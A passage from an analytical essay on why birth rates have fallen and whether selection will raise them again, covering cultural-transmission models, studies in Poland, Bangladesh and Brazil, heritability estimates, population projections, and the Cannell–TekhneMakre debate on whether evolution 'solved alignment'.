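Suppose couples who reject contraception have five children and couples who accept it have two, so that f = 0.6, and suppose h = 0.35 and ψ = 0.1. Without the effect of education, the left side is 0.7 × 1.315 = 0.92, and acceptance dies out. If γ = 0.6, the left side is 0.7 × 1.504 = 1.05, and acceptance spreads. Couples who accept contraception have two children in both cases.

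Conformity slows the spread of a new idea while few people hold it and speeds it up once most do. That could explain why births in some places stay high for decades and then fall quickly. The model also reproduces the usual order of the demographic transition if education lowers mortality and acceptance of contraception cannot spread without education. Deaths then fall first, and births fall only after average schooling has risen far enough. The model is less useful for predicting speed, because Denton and colleagues' simulations run for hundreds of generations, whereas real transitions have taken only a few. People in the model can also learn from their peers to accept contraception but not to reject it, so the model has the same one-way advantage as the simple example above.

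Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman extended the idea to several connected populations. A less educated group can then pick up small-family norms from a more educated neighbour, at a lower level of schooling than it would need on its own. This fits what demographers found across Europe and elsewhere. Births often fell at different times or speeds in neighbouring regions that were similarly developed but had different languages or religions, and declines spread from richer to poorer regions that shared a language or religion. It is hard to see why a language border would matter if parents were responding only to wages and the cost of schooling. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* cites the wide variation in fertility among countries at the same level of development as a further reason to suspect that people learn from one another.

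### Education and births in rural Poland

The education models imply that a woman's births depend on her neighbours' schooling as well as her own. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 1,995 women in 21 Polish villages and one town, all within about 30 square kilometres. The communities shared a religion and ethnic background, and most of the women's households still farmed for their own food. Women aged 45 and over had 3.81 children on average, with community averages ranging from 3.03 to 4.75. Poland's TFR was 1.38 at the time of the survey.

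A one-standard-deviation rise in a woman's own education, measured against her community's average, was associated with 13 per cent fewer children. A one-standard-deviation rise in the community's average education was associated with 18 per cent fewer, whatever the woman's own schooling. Colleran and colleagues allowed for other differences between the communities, such as wealth, population density and dependence on farming. Their model predicted 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

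They also tested several more detailed predictions. In the table, "economic" means that each woman chooses the best family size for her own circumstances.

| Prediction | Which theory predicts it | Result in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated women have fewer children when more of their neighbours have degrees | Cultural | Yes |
| Women in more educated communities have more educated friends and contacts | Cultural | Yes, by 12 per cent per standard deviation |
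| Their contacts include a larger share of peers | Cultural | No |
| Their contacts include a smaller share of relatives | Cultural | No |
| Family sizes are more alike where women's schooling is more alike | Economic | No |
| Neighbours' education lowers births most among highly educated women | Economic | No |

Family sizes became more alike as a community's average education rose, even where individual women's schooling varied widely. The differences between communities came from less educated women, since highly educated women did not have even fewer children when they lived among other educated women. Almost half of the women's contacts lived outside their community, so influence may also have come from farther away. The unchanged share of relatives among the women's contacts counts against the kin influence hypothesis, at least as an explanation of these differences.

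The result is good evidence that a woman's family size depends on more than her own circumstances, but not that she copied her neighbours. The survey compared communities at one time, and many of the children were born decades earlier, when average schooling was probably lower. Small families may also have raised average schooling, because parents with fewer children could keep them at school longer. A village with many graduates may have better schools and more contacts with employers, which makes schooling more worthwhile for every child there. A less educated mother could have fewer children for that reason, without imitating anyone. Colleran accepts in her later review that researchers can often interpret differences between groups as either cultural or economic.

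### Bangladesh and Brazil

Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013) compared the theories using data from rural Bangladesh, where births had recently fallen fast. They tested how well three kinds of statistical model accounted for women's births and surviving children. The first kind was based on the risk of death, the second on the costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children, and the third on the spread of small-family norms. The cost-benefit models did best, although the results also suggested that the causes work together.

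This is the strongest direct evidence against a mainly cultural explanation, but it may underestimate learning. Colleran and colleagues argue that studies based only on individual characteristics will miss influences that a whole community shares. If everyone in a village hears the same new ideas about family size, comparing the women cannot reveal the effect of those ideas. Colleran also suggests that learning may matter more later in a decline. She observes that evidence of social transmission has been hard to find in populations at an early stage, while studies of those at later stages, including the Polish one, have found strong effects.

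In Brazil, people's exposure to small families changed without a matching change in the cost of children. The television network Globo made nearly all of the country's popular soap operas, and the families in them were much smaller than real ones. Its signal reached different areas in different years. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used this difference in timing, along with census data from 1970 to 1991, to study how the soap operas affected fertility. Women in areas that received the signal had fewer births. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, as we would expect if viewers had learned to stop having children sooner.

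Television could also have reduced births by giving couples something else to do in the evening, or by advertising things to spend money on. But parents in these areas also tended to name their children after soap opera characters, which suggests that they took ideas from the programmes. A television signal does not raise the wages of educated workers, so this is better evidence of social learning than the Polish comparison. It shows that learning can lower births in a country where they are already falling, but not what started the fall.

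### Where the first small families came from

Most cultural models assume that high-status people already have few children and that others copy them. Colleran considers this a serious gap because the models don't explain why high-status people began having fewer children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women, describes the same assumption and adds that the models should allow for the barriers that the poorest people face in adopting new behaviour, such as lack of money and pressure from relatives.

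One reply is that a model of how small families spread does not have to explain how they began, just as a model of an epidemic can start from the first few cases. Colleran accepts this but wants the field to work on the origin too. Richerson and Boyd's competition for posts is one explanation of the origin. Hanson offers another, which he thinks fits earlier centuries better. Wealthy parents with few children could invest more in each, so their children ended up with higher status. Anyone who then copied high-status people would pick up the habit of having few children, even if nobody had limited births to gain status. Economists can supply a third, since the wealthy may have gained more than others from a higher return to schooling.

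If that third explanation is right, the economic and cultural theories cover different phases and don't conflict. This makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose a clerk sees that the town's doctor has two children, and also stops at two. The clerk may admire the doctor's way of life and have a small family as a side effect of adopting it. Or the clerk may have concluded from the doctor's example that two well-educated children are a better investment than four. The birth register would look the same in both cases. Many behavioural ecologists would say that copying is merely how the clerk learned the costs and benefits, and that those explain the small family.

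Colleran replies that norms affect how people judge those costs and benefits, and that norms can change in ways that reduce reproduction. She also objects to treating schools and labour markets as fixed conditions to which families adjust, because people created them and could change them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show which theory is right. A better test would follow people who move between places with similar wages and schools but different family sizes. Colleran reports that migrants adopt some of a new country's values within a generation, but says that whether they also adopt its reproductive norms needs further study.

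Whatever the answer, the cultural models fit the Uppsala records, because they do not need small families to pay off in descendants.

### Low fertility as cultural drift

Hanson goes further than Richerson and Boyd and treats small families as one symptom of a general decline in the quality of norms. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* calls the underlying problem maladaptive cultural change, and Hanson calls the process cultural drift. Cultural evolutionists usually use that term for random changes in how common a habit is, which matter most when many people learn from a few. Hanson uses it more broadly to mean that norms keep changing while there is too little variety and selection among cultures to weed out harmful changes.

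He accepts that births might recover if people from large families make up a growing share of the population, but he expects norms, values and marks of status to keep getting worse in other ways. Even if the Amish or Haredim (strictly observant Jews) replaced everyone else, he expects their culture would drift badly too, unless they limited change better than modern societies have, or kept more variety or selection among cultures.

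The evidence on births supports part of Hanson's argument. Small families reduce fitness in modern Sweden, and the Brazilian study suggests that people can learn to have them. The evidence is much weaker for his wider claim that he expects other norms, from work ethic to hospitality, to deteriorate too. He took his list of these norms from ChatGPT, and his post gives no evidence that any of them has deteriorated. Random drift would also send societies in different directions, but births have fallen almost everywhere. A steady pressure, such as prestige or the cost of schooling, explains that better. Hanson might answer, as his call for more variety suggests, that societies now copy one another so much that they drift together.

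Colleran suggests that competition between groups could instead favour small families. When a country's births fall, it has more workers for each child for some decades, which speeds up economic growth. Other countries then imitate it, and migrants move there. The small-family norm could therefore spread between countries even as the families that follow it make up a shrinking share of the gene pool. Colleran presents this as a hypothesis that researchers have yet to work out for fertility. Even if it is correct, migrants could make up for missing births only while other countries still had large families.

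## Checking whether selection is raising fertility again

While small-family habits were spreading, the people who resisted them had more children than everyone else. If parents pass on whatever made them resist, each generation will contain more people like them, and births should eventually rise. In most of the world, births began falling less than a century ago, so today's birth rates may not yet show how selection responds.

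### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a simple formula for how fast a trait responds to selection:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's population average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. The selection differential, S, is the parents' average, weighted by how many offspring each leaves, minus the average of their whole generation. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces average a kilogram heavier than the flock's, and h² is 0.3, the lambs will grow fleeces about 0.3 kilograms heavier than the flock's old average.

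When the trait is the number of children, selection happens without anyone choosing the parents. Suppose that two women in ten have no children, two have one, four have two, one has three and one has four. They have 17 children, an average of 1.7. But the average child comes from a family of about 2.5 children, because large families contain more children and childless women contribute none. S, the difference between the two averages, is about 0.8. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would average about 1.95 children, and the generation after that would be above replacement level.

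That result holds only if nothing else changes. Heritability describes differences between people living in similar conditions, and a change in those conditions can lower everyone's fertility at once.

### How far family size is heritable

Twin studies are the usual way to measure heritability. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If family sizes correlate at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.3. The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar lives than fraternal twins for reasons other than their genes.

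*Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* puts heritability estimates from twin and family studies between 25 and 50 per cent. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite a median of 33 per cent for the United States and slightly more than a quarter for Danish twins. They also describe an early estimate by R. A. Fisher, who found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had. The effect roughly halves with each generation, as a genetic effect should. A mother supplies half of her daughter's genes, so doubling 0.21 gives the heritability Fisher suggested, about 0.4.

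Before the demographic transition, the figure was close to zero. Selection tends to remove genetic differences in any trait closely tied to reproduction, because the less successful variants disappear. New conditions can make other genetic differences affect fertility. Murphy and Wang give an example in *The Impact of Intergenerationally-Transmitted Fertility and Nuptuality on Population Dynamics*. When sex usually led to births, a person who loved sex but was indifferent to children might have had as many children as a person who loved children but was indifferent to sex. With contraception, the second person will probably have more children, so selection can now favour the wish for children.

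Heritability can also change quickly. Murphy and Wang report that among Danish women born around 1890, it fell from over 50 per cent to under 10 per cent between groups born about ten years apart. The women's living conditions must have determined how much genetic differences mattered.

Genome-wide studies compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to find the variants involved. Mathieson, Day and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, combined 45 studies covering 785,604 people of European ancestry. They found 43 places in the genome associated with the number of children or with childlessness. Some also affect puberty, sex hormones or the age at menopause, while others may work through behaviour. Each effect is small. The variant most strongly linked to childlessness raises the odds of it by about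 5 per cent, which would move a 20 per cent chance to about 21 per cent. One variant, in a region called FADS, has been under selection for thousands of years and still is.

The same genetic variant can affect fertility differently in different groups. Mathieson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.74 between the genetic influences on how many children men and women have. Collins and Page cite a study by Tropf and colleagues of 31,396 people from six countries, which suggests that different genes affect fertility in different places. For example, a variant that made people impatient with school might lead to earlier births where most young adults study, but have no effect where none do.

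This weakens any forecast that covers several generations. Selection in one generation spreads the variants that raised births in that generation. If other variants matter by the time the grandchildren become parents, much of the gain is lost. Genome-wide studies are also poor at finding rare variants, as *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* points out, so we cannot tell from the variants found so far how much of the effect would last.

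However, high fertility does seem to last for at least two generations. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) cites research showing that genes that influence how many children people have also influence how many grandchildren they have. This agrees with the Uppsala records, in which large families did not lose their lead in later generations.

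### A forecast that includes heritability

The UN's projections assume that once a country has completed the transition, its fertility will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation. They set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the usual range of 0.2 to 0.4, and generation length at 30 years. The table compares the projected TFRs for 2095–2100.

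| | UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

They project a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN method, and estimate a less than 5 per cent chance that it will stabilize this century.

The size of the rise depends on an assumption about how family sizes vary. Collins and Page used the Poisson distribution, in which the variance (a measure of spread) equals the mean. The selection differential for number of children is the variance divided by the mean, so in their model it is always 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its level, or 0.05 every five years. Over the 85 years to 2100, that adds 0.85, taking a continent from 1.6 to 2.45. In the example of the ten women, where the variance was smaller than the mean, the rise was about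 0.25. In a population where nearly everyone had exactly two children, selection would raise fertility much less.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that a model of this kind makes fertility rise continually in every country that has completed the transition, whereas rich countries have experienced the opposite for half a century. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad return to above replacement level, but the rate has since fallen further below that level in countries such as the United States and Sweden. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that the world's current TFR is at most 2.19, which is already below the level that Collins and Page projected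 for the end of the century.

These figures do not refute the mechanism. Collins and Page said that new cultural or environmental changes could delay the rise, and births might have fallen further without selection. But the figures show that selection is weak compared with the changes working against it. In the model, selection adds about 0.1 children per woman in a decade, while Singapore's TFR fell by 0.37 in the last decade.

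### Whether high-fertility groups must take over

A more general version of the argument does not depend on genes. If some group has more children than everyone else and its children do the same, the group must eventually make up most of the population, and average fertility must rise towards the group's.

Suppose that 10 per cent of women belong to a minority that averages 2.4 children, and the other 90 per cent average 1.6. Replacement level is 2.1. If all the minority's children stay in it, each generation of the minority is 2.4/2.1 ≈ 1.14 times the size of the last, while the majority shrinks to 1.6/2.1 ≈ 0.76 times its size. If instead 30 per cent of the minority's children leave and live like the majority, and nobody joins, each generation of the minority is 1.14 × 0.7 ≈ 0.8 times the size of the last. The table starts with 100 women.

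| Generation | Minority if all stay | Majority if all stay | Minority if 30% leave | Majority if 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 11 | 69 | 8 | 72 |
| 2 | 13 | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 46 |
| 4 | 17 | 30 | 4 | 37 |
| 5 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 29 |

If everyone stays, the minority makes up about 46 per cent of the population after five generations, and average fertility has risen from 1.68 to 1.97. The population has still fallen by more than half, and it does not begin to grow until about the eighth generation, more than two centuries after the start. If 30 per cent leave, the minority shrinks by a fifth in each generation. The whole population happens to shrink at the same rate, so the minority's share stays at 10 per cent and average fertility never rises, although women in the minority always have 50 per cent more children than other women.

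Arenberg and colleagues state the general condition. If p is the share of children who keep the group's ways, F is the group's fertility divided by replacement level, and nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

p × F > 1

With 2.4 children per woman, the minority has to keep seven of every eight children to avoid shrinking. If outsiders can join, a group can lose somewhat more, but decline is still possible. In one of Arenberg and colleagues' examples, women in the high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters and keep 80 per cent of them, while other women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. That population shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation, even though women from large families tend to have large families, a correlation many writers had taken as proof that births must recover.

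The condition also depends on the group's own fertility staying high. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, and compared how many children women born at different times between 1950 and 1989 had had by the age of 30. The number fell in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and the number fell in every group. A group can therefore keep having more children than its neighbours while dropping below replacement level.

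### How much transmission has raised births so far

Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used surveys of mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries to estimate how much higher fertility was because women from large families were overrepresented, compared with what it would have been if every family had contributed equally. In countries with a TFR below 3, the difference averaged 4 per cent, or about 0.1 children per woman where women have 2.5 on average.

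Collins and Page's model predicts a much larger increase, since 0.3 more children per generation is a rise of 19 per cent for a population averaging 1.6. The comparison is not exact, because evidence cited by Vogl suggests that family size passes more weakly from mothers to daughters in developing countries than in rich ones. He also found that the link can disappear or reverse when births begin to fall. The better-off parents who had the most children could also send them to school, and their educated daughters were among the first to have small families. Women from the largest families therefore sometimes had the fewest children, and selection cannot favour a family trait that reverses from one generation to the next.

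The link may have strengthened since then. Collins and Page cite Danish research on people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1 per cent of the children born to people of those birth years by the end of 1994. They were only about 26 by then, so part of the difference may come from having children earlier. In France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that the link between a woman's family size and her parents' weakened. After allowing for social differences, it was about half as strong in the 1960s birth cohorts as among women born in the late 1920s.

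Murphy and Wang used a simulation based on the population history of England and Wales to estimate the effect of a lasting link between mothers' and daughters' fertility. They assumed that from 1880 half of daughters inherited exactly their mother's tendency to have children, and the rest drew theirs at random. By 2050 the TFR was about 0.3 higher than with no inheritance, and the population was about two and a half times as large. They did not intend this as a forecast, but it shows that a modest link can have a large effect on population size over 170 years if it never weakens.

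### New lifestyles as a counterweight

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled the opposing effects of selection and the spread of new ways of living on fertility. People in the model inherit a preference for large or small families, but they can adopt a small-family lifestyle only if someone around them already lives that way. Colleran notes that the model starts with 80 per cent of people preferring small families. At first they have nobody to copy, so births stay high. When the lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among them and births fall. But the 20 per cent who prefer large families keep having them, their children inherit the preference, and births eventually recover.

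In another version, low fertility lasts, but only if new lifestyles that discourage childbearing keep appearing at a high rate. People whose ancestors were not drawn to long careers might still be drawn to something that did not exist in their ancestors' time. If selection adds 0.3 children per generation, new lifestyles have to take away about 0.3 per generation to keep fertility constant.

Collins and Page accept that this could happen, and mention virtual reality as a possible future cause. But they argue that many of the big changes are already over in rich countries, where couples control their fertility almost completely, child mortality is near zero, and nearly as many women as men have jobs. The people whose families stayed large through these changes are a growing share of the population, so a new influence would have to be of a different kind to affect them.

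In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson is sceptical that selection would reverse the decline now, when it did not do so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or in the last few centuries. A comment defending the 2019 paper replies that anyone who expects a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep outweighing an effect that accumulates. Both points are fair. Culture has outweighed selection for six or seven generations over the past two centuries, but change was unusually rapid in that period, and nobody knows whether that pace will continue.

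### The Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews

Some religious groups easily satisfy the condition for growth. The North American Amish number roughly 400,000, and their population has doubled about every 20 years. By the usual estimates, women have six or seven children and about 85 per cent of children join the church as adults. These estimates are consistent with the doubling time. An average of 6.5 children is about 3.1 times replacement level, and 3.1 × 0.85 ≈ 2.6, which is about the factor by which a population that doubles every 20 years grows in a 28-year generation. At that fertility, the Amish would stop growing only if they lost more than two-thirds of their children.

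Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have a little over six children on average, and their community grows by roughly 4 per cent a year, enough to double in about 18 years. Estimates of how many people leave depend on how researchers define membership, but with six children per woman, nearly two-thirds of each generation would have to leave before the group began to shrink.

Both groups limit their children's contact with outsiders through separate schools, dress and language. They therefore come close to the case in which daughters learn family size only from their mothers and a small-family habit dies out. They mainly pass on a way of life, and it is unknown whether genes contribute to their large families. Selection can favor large families even if genes don't contribute, and if the Amish multiply, the gene variants they happen to carry will multiply too.

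Projecting this growth forward is risky. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 100 million of them in 160 years. Long before then, they would run short of farmland and need to supply many of their own doctors, engineers and officials, who now come from outside. Training them would require the long schooling the Amish avoid. Fertility has also fallen in American religious groups that are less separate. Arenberg and colleagues report that completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among churchgoers and others alike. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

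### What a rebound would mean

Selection could raise births again without anyone changing their mind. Couples content with one child would still have one, but the descendants of people who wanted four would become more common. In alignment terms, selection would be correcting a product that was not aligned with the objective in the new conditions. So claim (b), that human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness, would still be true of the people alive today, even if births recovered this way.

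The correction would also be slow. At Collins and Page's rate of 0.3 children per generation, a population averaging 1.6 children would need about 50 years to reach replacement level and 240 years to reach four children. In the Uppsala records, fitness was still rising at four. In that time, conditions could change again and change which number of children maximizes fitness.

Even if selection did raise fertility again, the people it favoured would not necessarily aim at fitness. Selection would favour anything that led to more births in modern conditions, such as a stronger longing for babies, a religion that forbids contraception or a dislike of long education. A woman who wants five children because she loves babies is still motivated by a proxy for fitness, though one that leads to births even when contraception is available. If something other than a child could satisfy that longing,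 her descendants might have small families too.

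## Judging the claim that eight billion people prove success

Some writers think selection has nothing to correct because it has already succeeded by its own standard. Jacob Cannell defends this view in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a reply to Nate Soares. Soares, an AI alignment researcher, had argued that human abilities leapt ahead while the motives that once tied human behaviour to fitness failed to keep up. He called such a jump a "sharp left turn" and expected AI systems to make one too.

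### Scoring evolution by copies of the human genome

Cannell treats natural selection as an optimizer and suggests scoring it by something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans, which rises and falls with the population. Brains are also optimizers, with goals of their own. He argues that if those goals had conflicted badly with what selection optimizes for, the score would have collapsed towards zero, for example because people had become too intelligent to bother reproducing. Instead, he estimates that humans score above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1.

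Humans do far outnumber the other great apes. Conservationists estimate that there are around 300,000 western gorillas, somewhat fewer chimpanzees, about 100,000 Bornean orangutans and perhaps 20,000 bonobos, and the remaining species are rarer still. The 8.2 billion humans outnumber western gorillas by about 27,000 to one and bonobos by about 400,000 to one. People have cut down much of the apes' forest, which inflates these ratios, but even with ten times as many gorillas, the ratio would be more than 2,500 to one. The most common large wild mammals, such as white-tailed deer, number in the tens of millions at most.

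Another version of the argument is ecological. Humans dominate nearly every ecosystem on land, except areas they have set aside as parks, and they have fished many marine species to collapse. They have done this despite contraception, pornography and adoption. Supporters add that a species with a much stronger drive to reproduce might have wrecked the ecosystems it depends on.

One commenter under Cannell's post suggests measuring success by total body mass. By that measure cattle beat humans, because humans breed them for food. Chickens also outnumber humans by about three to one. Breeders have largely removed the urge to sit on eggs from commercial laying hens, and incubators hatch the chicks. Laying hens are still one of the most numerous kinds of bird that have ever lived, although they have largely lost a motive their ancestors needed to reproduce. A population can be large with almost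 any set of motives, as long as something ensures that the animals reproduce.

Cannell also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find traces of earlier cases, such as the ruined cities of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. Nobody has found any. But as a commenter replies, we would also find none if species this intelligent hardly ever evolve. Since we know of only one such species, the missing ruins are weak evidence about how often they fail.

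### Whether copies are the right thing to count

TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer who debated Cannell under his post and in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, rejects population size as the measure of success. Selection favours genes that gain share within the gene pool, whatever happens to the size of the species. TekhneMakre imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, although each copy slightly reduces everyone's offspring. This gene will spread to the whole species even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it helps the species.

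The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the harmful gene. Carriers always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and all offspring inherit their parent's version of the gene. Without the gene, the population grows by 5 per cent per generation. As the gene spreads, everyone has fewer offspring. Once everyone carries it, the population shrinks by 12 per cent per generation.

| Generation | Share carrying the gene | Population |
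|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 22% | 1,310 |
| 20 | 43% | 1,350 |
| 30 | 66% | 950 |
| 40 | 83% | 450 |

Someone who judged this gene by population size in generation 20 would call it a success. By generation 40 the population has fallen to a third of its generation 20 size, even though selection has favoured the gene throughout.

The same thing can happen in real species. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes an example from a biology textbook, in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken, so the new trees take over. But trunks take a lot of resources to grow, and once every plant has one, the trees shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

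Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger units, including local groups and whole species. A gene that ruins its group will disappear along with the group, and organisms have evolved defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the organism's expense. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between groups happens but thinks it contributed very little to the evolution of human brains compared with selection within the species. That is the usual view in biology, and Lack's reasoning about clutch sizes supports it.

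Cannell also replies that the details don't matter because humans are a success on any reasonable measure. Gene share is an exception, because it can't show that a whole species is a success or a failure. It can only identify individuals or families who could have increased their genes' share and did not.

Measuring success by a gene's share of the gene pool also has a weakness, which Cannell's supporters noticed. A gene that cut a species from a million animals to ten, but spread to all ten, would have a 100% share. If the species then died out, there would be no gene pool left to measure. Headcount therefore still matters for explaining which species exist today. TekhneMakre adds that selection comes closer to favouring larger populations when a species has room to expand, though such periods are usually short. Humans have kept making more room through farming and medicine, so share and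 headcount may have matched more closely for them than for most animals.

### The sperm-bank argument

TekhneMakre's second objection is that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Many couples who could raise more children use contraception, and few men show much interest in donating sperm. A man who cared above all about his genes would pay a sperm bank to take his donation, but many banks have to pay the men. A Public Discourse opinion piece critical of the business gives a fee of $50 to $100 per donation and supposes that very few men would donate without it.

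Changes in the rules on donor anonymity are better evidence than that guess. BioEdge (2025) describes work by the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen and representatives of American fertility clinics. After Sweden ended donor anonymity in 1985, the number of new donors dropped from 200 a year to 30. At a large American sperm bank, 28 per cent of donors would refuse to donate without anonymity. A possible visit from an adult son or daughter would be a minor drawback for someone who wanted descendants, but it seems to have put off most potential donors in Sweden.

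According to BioEdge, sperm banks in Britain and Australia are not allowed to pay donors and still find some, but both countries have had shortages. Recruitment campaigns there have presented the donor as a soldier serving his country or as a hero rescuing a woman in distress. The recruiters evidently expected these appeals to work better than the prospect of many descendants.

The sperm-bank argument is slightly weaker than it sounds. Banks reject most applicants, so many men would gain nothing by applying, and rules often limit how many families one donor can help to create. But a man who wanted to maximize his descendants would have applied to find out whether a bank would accept him, and hardly any men have.

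Women have passed up similar chances. In a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Ben Pace estimates that many women could have 50 to 100 children if other women carried the pregnancies. He expects that in a world of fitness maximizers, rich women would pay poor women to do this on a large scale, and the population would be at least ten times what it is. Shoshannah Tekofsky replies that a woman who tried it would face public condemnation and perhaps legal penalties, and that her children might suffer too. She also thinks that a person who sees the best course but is too afraid to take it can still be maximizing within her limits. Her point about social penalties is fair for individual women today, but it does less to explain why nearly everyone finds the idea repellent, since a population of maximizers would have no reason to condemn it.

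Cannell does not deny that most people ignore these opportunities, though he notes that some men donate sperm unpaid or even at the risk of prison. His main answer is that individual failures to reproduce are normal. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection preserves only a few of many variants. He treats childlessness by choice as equivalent to childlessness from early death, because in terms of selection both are failures of some part of the body. He also argues that a brain running on about 20 watts could not work out the fitness consequences of each action, so a collection of proxy motives was the best design available.

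TekhneMakre replies that the reason for childlessness matters when the question is what a person was trying to do. Both are right about the questions they are asking. A man who dies of malaria at 15 and a man who chooses a vasectomy at 25 may both leave no children, but only the second case tells us something about what people want. Cannell's point about computing power explains why selection would produce proxy motives, but it doesn't show that those motives still work. The Uppsala records suggest that they no longer do.

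### Why the population grew

The size of the human population is limited evidence about human motives, because a stronger desire for children did not cause its growth. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950 and has more than three times as many now, while births per woman have fallen by more than half. The growth came from lower death rates and the large young generations that followed.

The long-run record leads to the same conclusion. If there were 300,000 people 70,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.4 per cent per generation to reach 8.2 billion, assuming 2,500 generations of 28 years. The average couple therefore had about 2.01 children who survived to become parents, although women in populations without birth control typically gave birth about six times. With a slightly higher death rate, humans with the same desires would have become rare or extinct.

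Cannell can reply that human brains brought the death rate down. Farming, sanitation and vaccines exist because people made plans and carried them out. On his account, brains pursuing their own goals have largely shaped the world of the past 10,000 years, and humans have still scored very highly on fitness. Any mismatch between those goals and fitness must therefore have had a small net effect.

TekhneMakre makes the strongest argument against treating eight billion people as proof of success. Food, safety and technology help with almost any goal, so people will acquire them whatever they ultimately want. While people were still gaining these things, they also had more descendants as a result. TekhneMakre argues that to learn what people want, we should look at what they do once such needs no longer constrain them. For example, one shopkeeper might want to build a family firm and another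 to retire early. Both work hard for ten years and their shops grow equally fast, and they start to behave differently only when they have money to spare.

Birth rates fit this description, since people have had fewer children as they have gained more control over death and hunger. There are exceptions, such as Thailand's very low fertility, but no large rich country has returned to families of six.

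### How long the score lasts

Cannell's score describes the population at one date and will change if births stay low. At 1.5 children per woman, with replacement level at 2.1, each generation would be about 29 per cent smaller than the last (1.5/2.1 ≈ 0.71). After ten generations, the population would be about 3.5 per cent of its original size, so eight billion people would become about 280 million.

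The table compares this with other assumptions but leaves out the decades of growth that a young population would have first. Its two rebound cases use figures from the debate over whether selection is raising fertility again.

| Assumption about births | Population after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 1.8 children per woman throughout | 1.7 billion |
| 1.5 throughout | 280 million |
| 0.75 throughout, as in South Korea | 270,000 |
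| 1.5 at first, rising by 0.3 per generation to 2.1 and staying there | 4.9 billion |
| A tenth of women average 2.4 and keep all their children in the group, while the rest average 1.6 | 3.5 billion and rising |

If women averaged 1.5 children for ten generations, or about 300 years, humans would still outnumber today's western gorillas by more than 900 to one, so the decline would not overturn Cannell's verdict. He sets a low bar, since he would count even a future with a few million people as a partial success. At 1.5 children, the population would drop to eight million after about 20 generations and to gorilla numbers after about 30, or some 900 years. With South Korean fertility everywhere, it would reach gorilla numbers in only ten generations.

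Nobody knows which row is closest, because it is unclear whether new influences will keep lowering births faster than selection can raise them, as they have so far. Even with a rebound, the population could shrink a great deal first. In the last row, it drops to about three billion before it starts to recover.

Cannell objects in principle to arguments that rely on predictions. He says that evidence consists of what has already happened, and that it is circular to predict that humanity will die out and then cite the prediction as proof that evolution failed. This is a good reply to people who assume an AI catastrophe or expect humans to abandon their bodies for computers. It works less well against the birth figures, because the fall has already happened in nearly every country, though it is speculative that it will continue for ten generations. Cannell also makes a forecast when he says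 that humans are on course to be the most successful species ever if current trends continue, but the current trend in births is down.

### What depends on the yardstick and the date

Much of the disagreement is over how much success is enough. One of Cannell's critics estimates that humanity, even if it succeeds in aligning AI, will end up with about 1 per cent of the value it could have had by evolution's standard, and calls this a failure. Cannell replies that the richest people own perhaps $100 billion out of a possible $100 trillion, and nobody calls them failures at being wealthy. He is comparing the outcome with extinction, while his critic is comparing it with the maximum. In a single essay, Dynomight calls people's neglect of sperm and egg donation a "monumental miss" and counts it a remarkable success that they still choose to have children after the invention of birth control.

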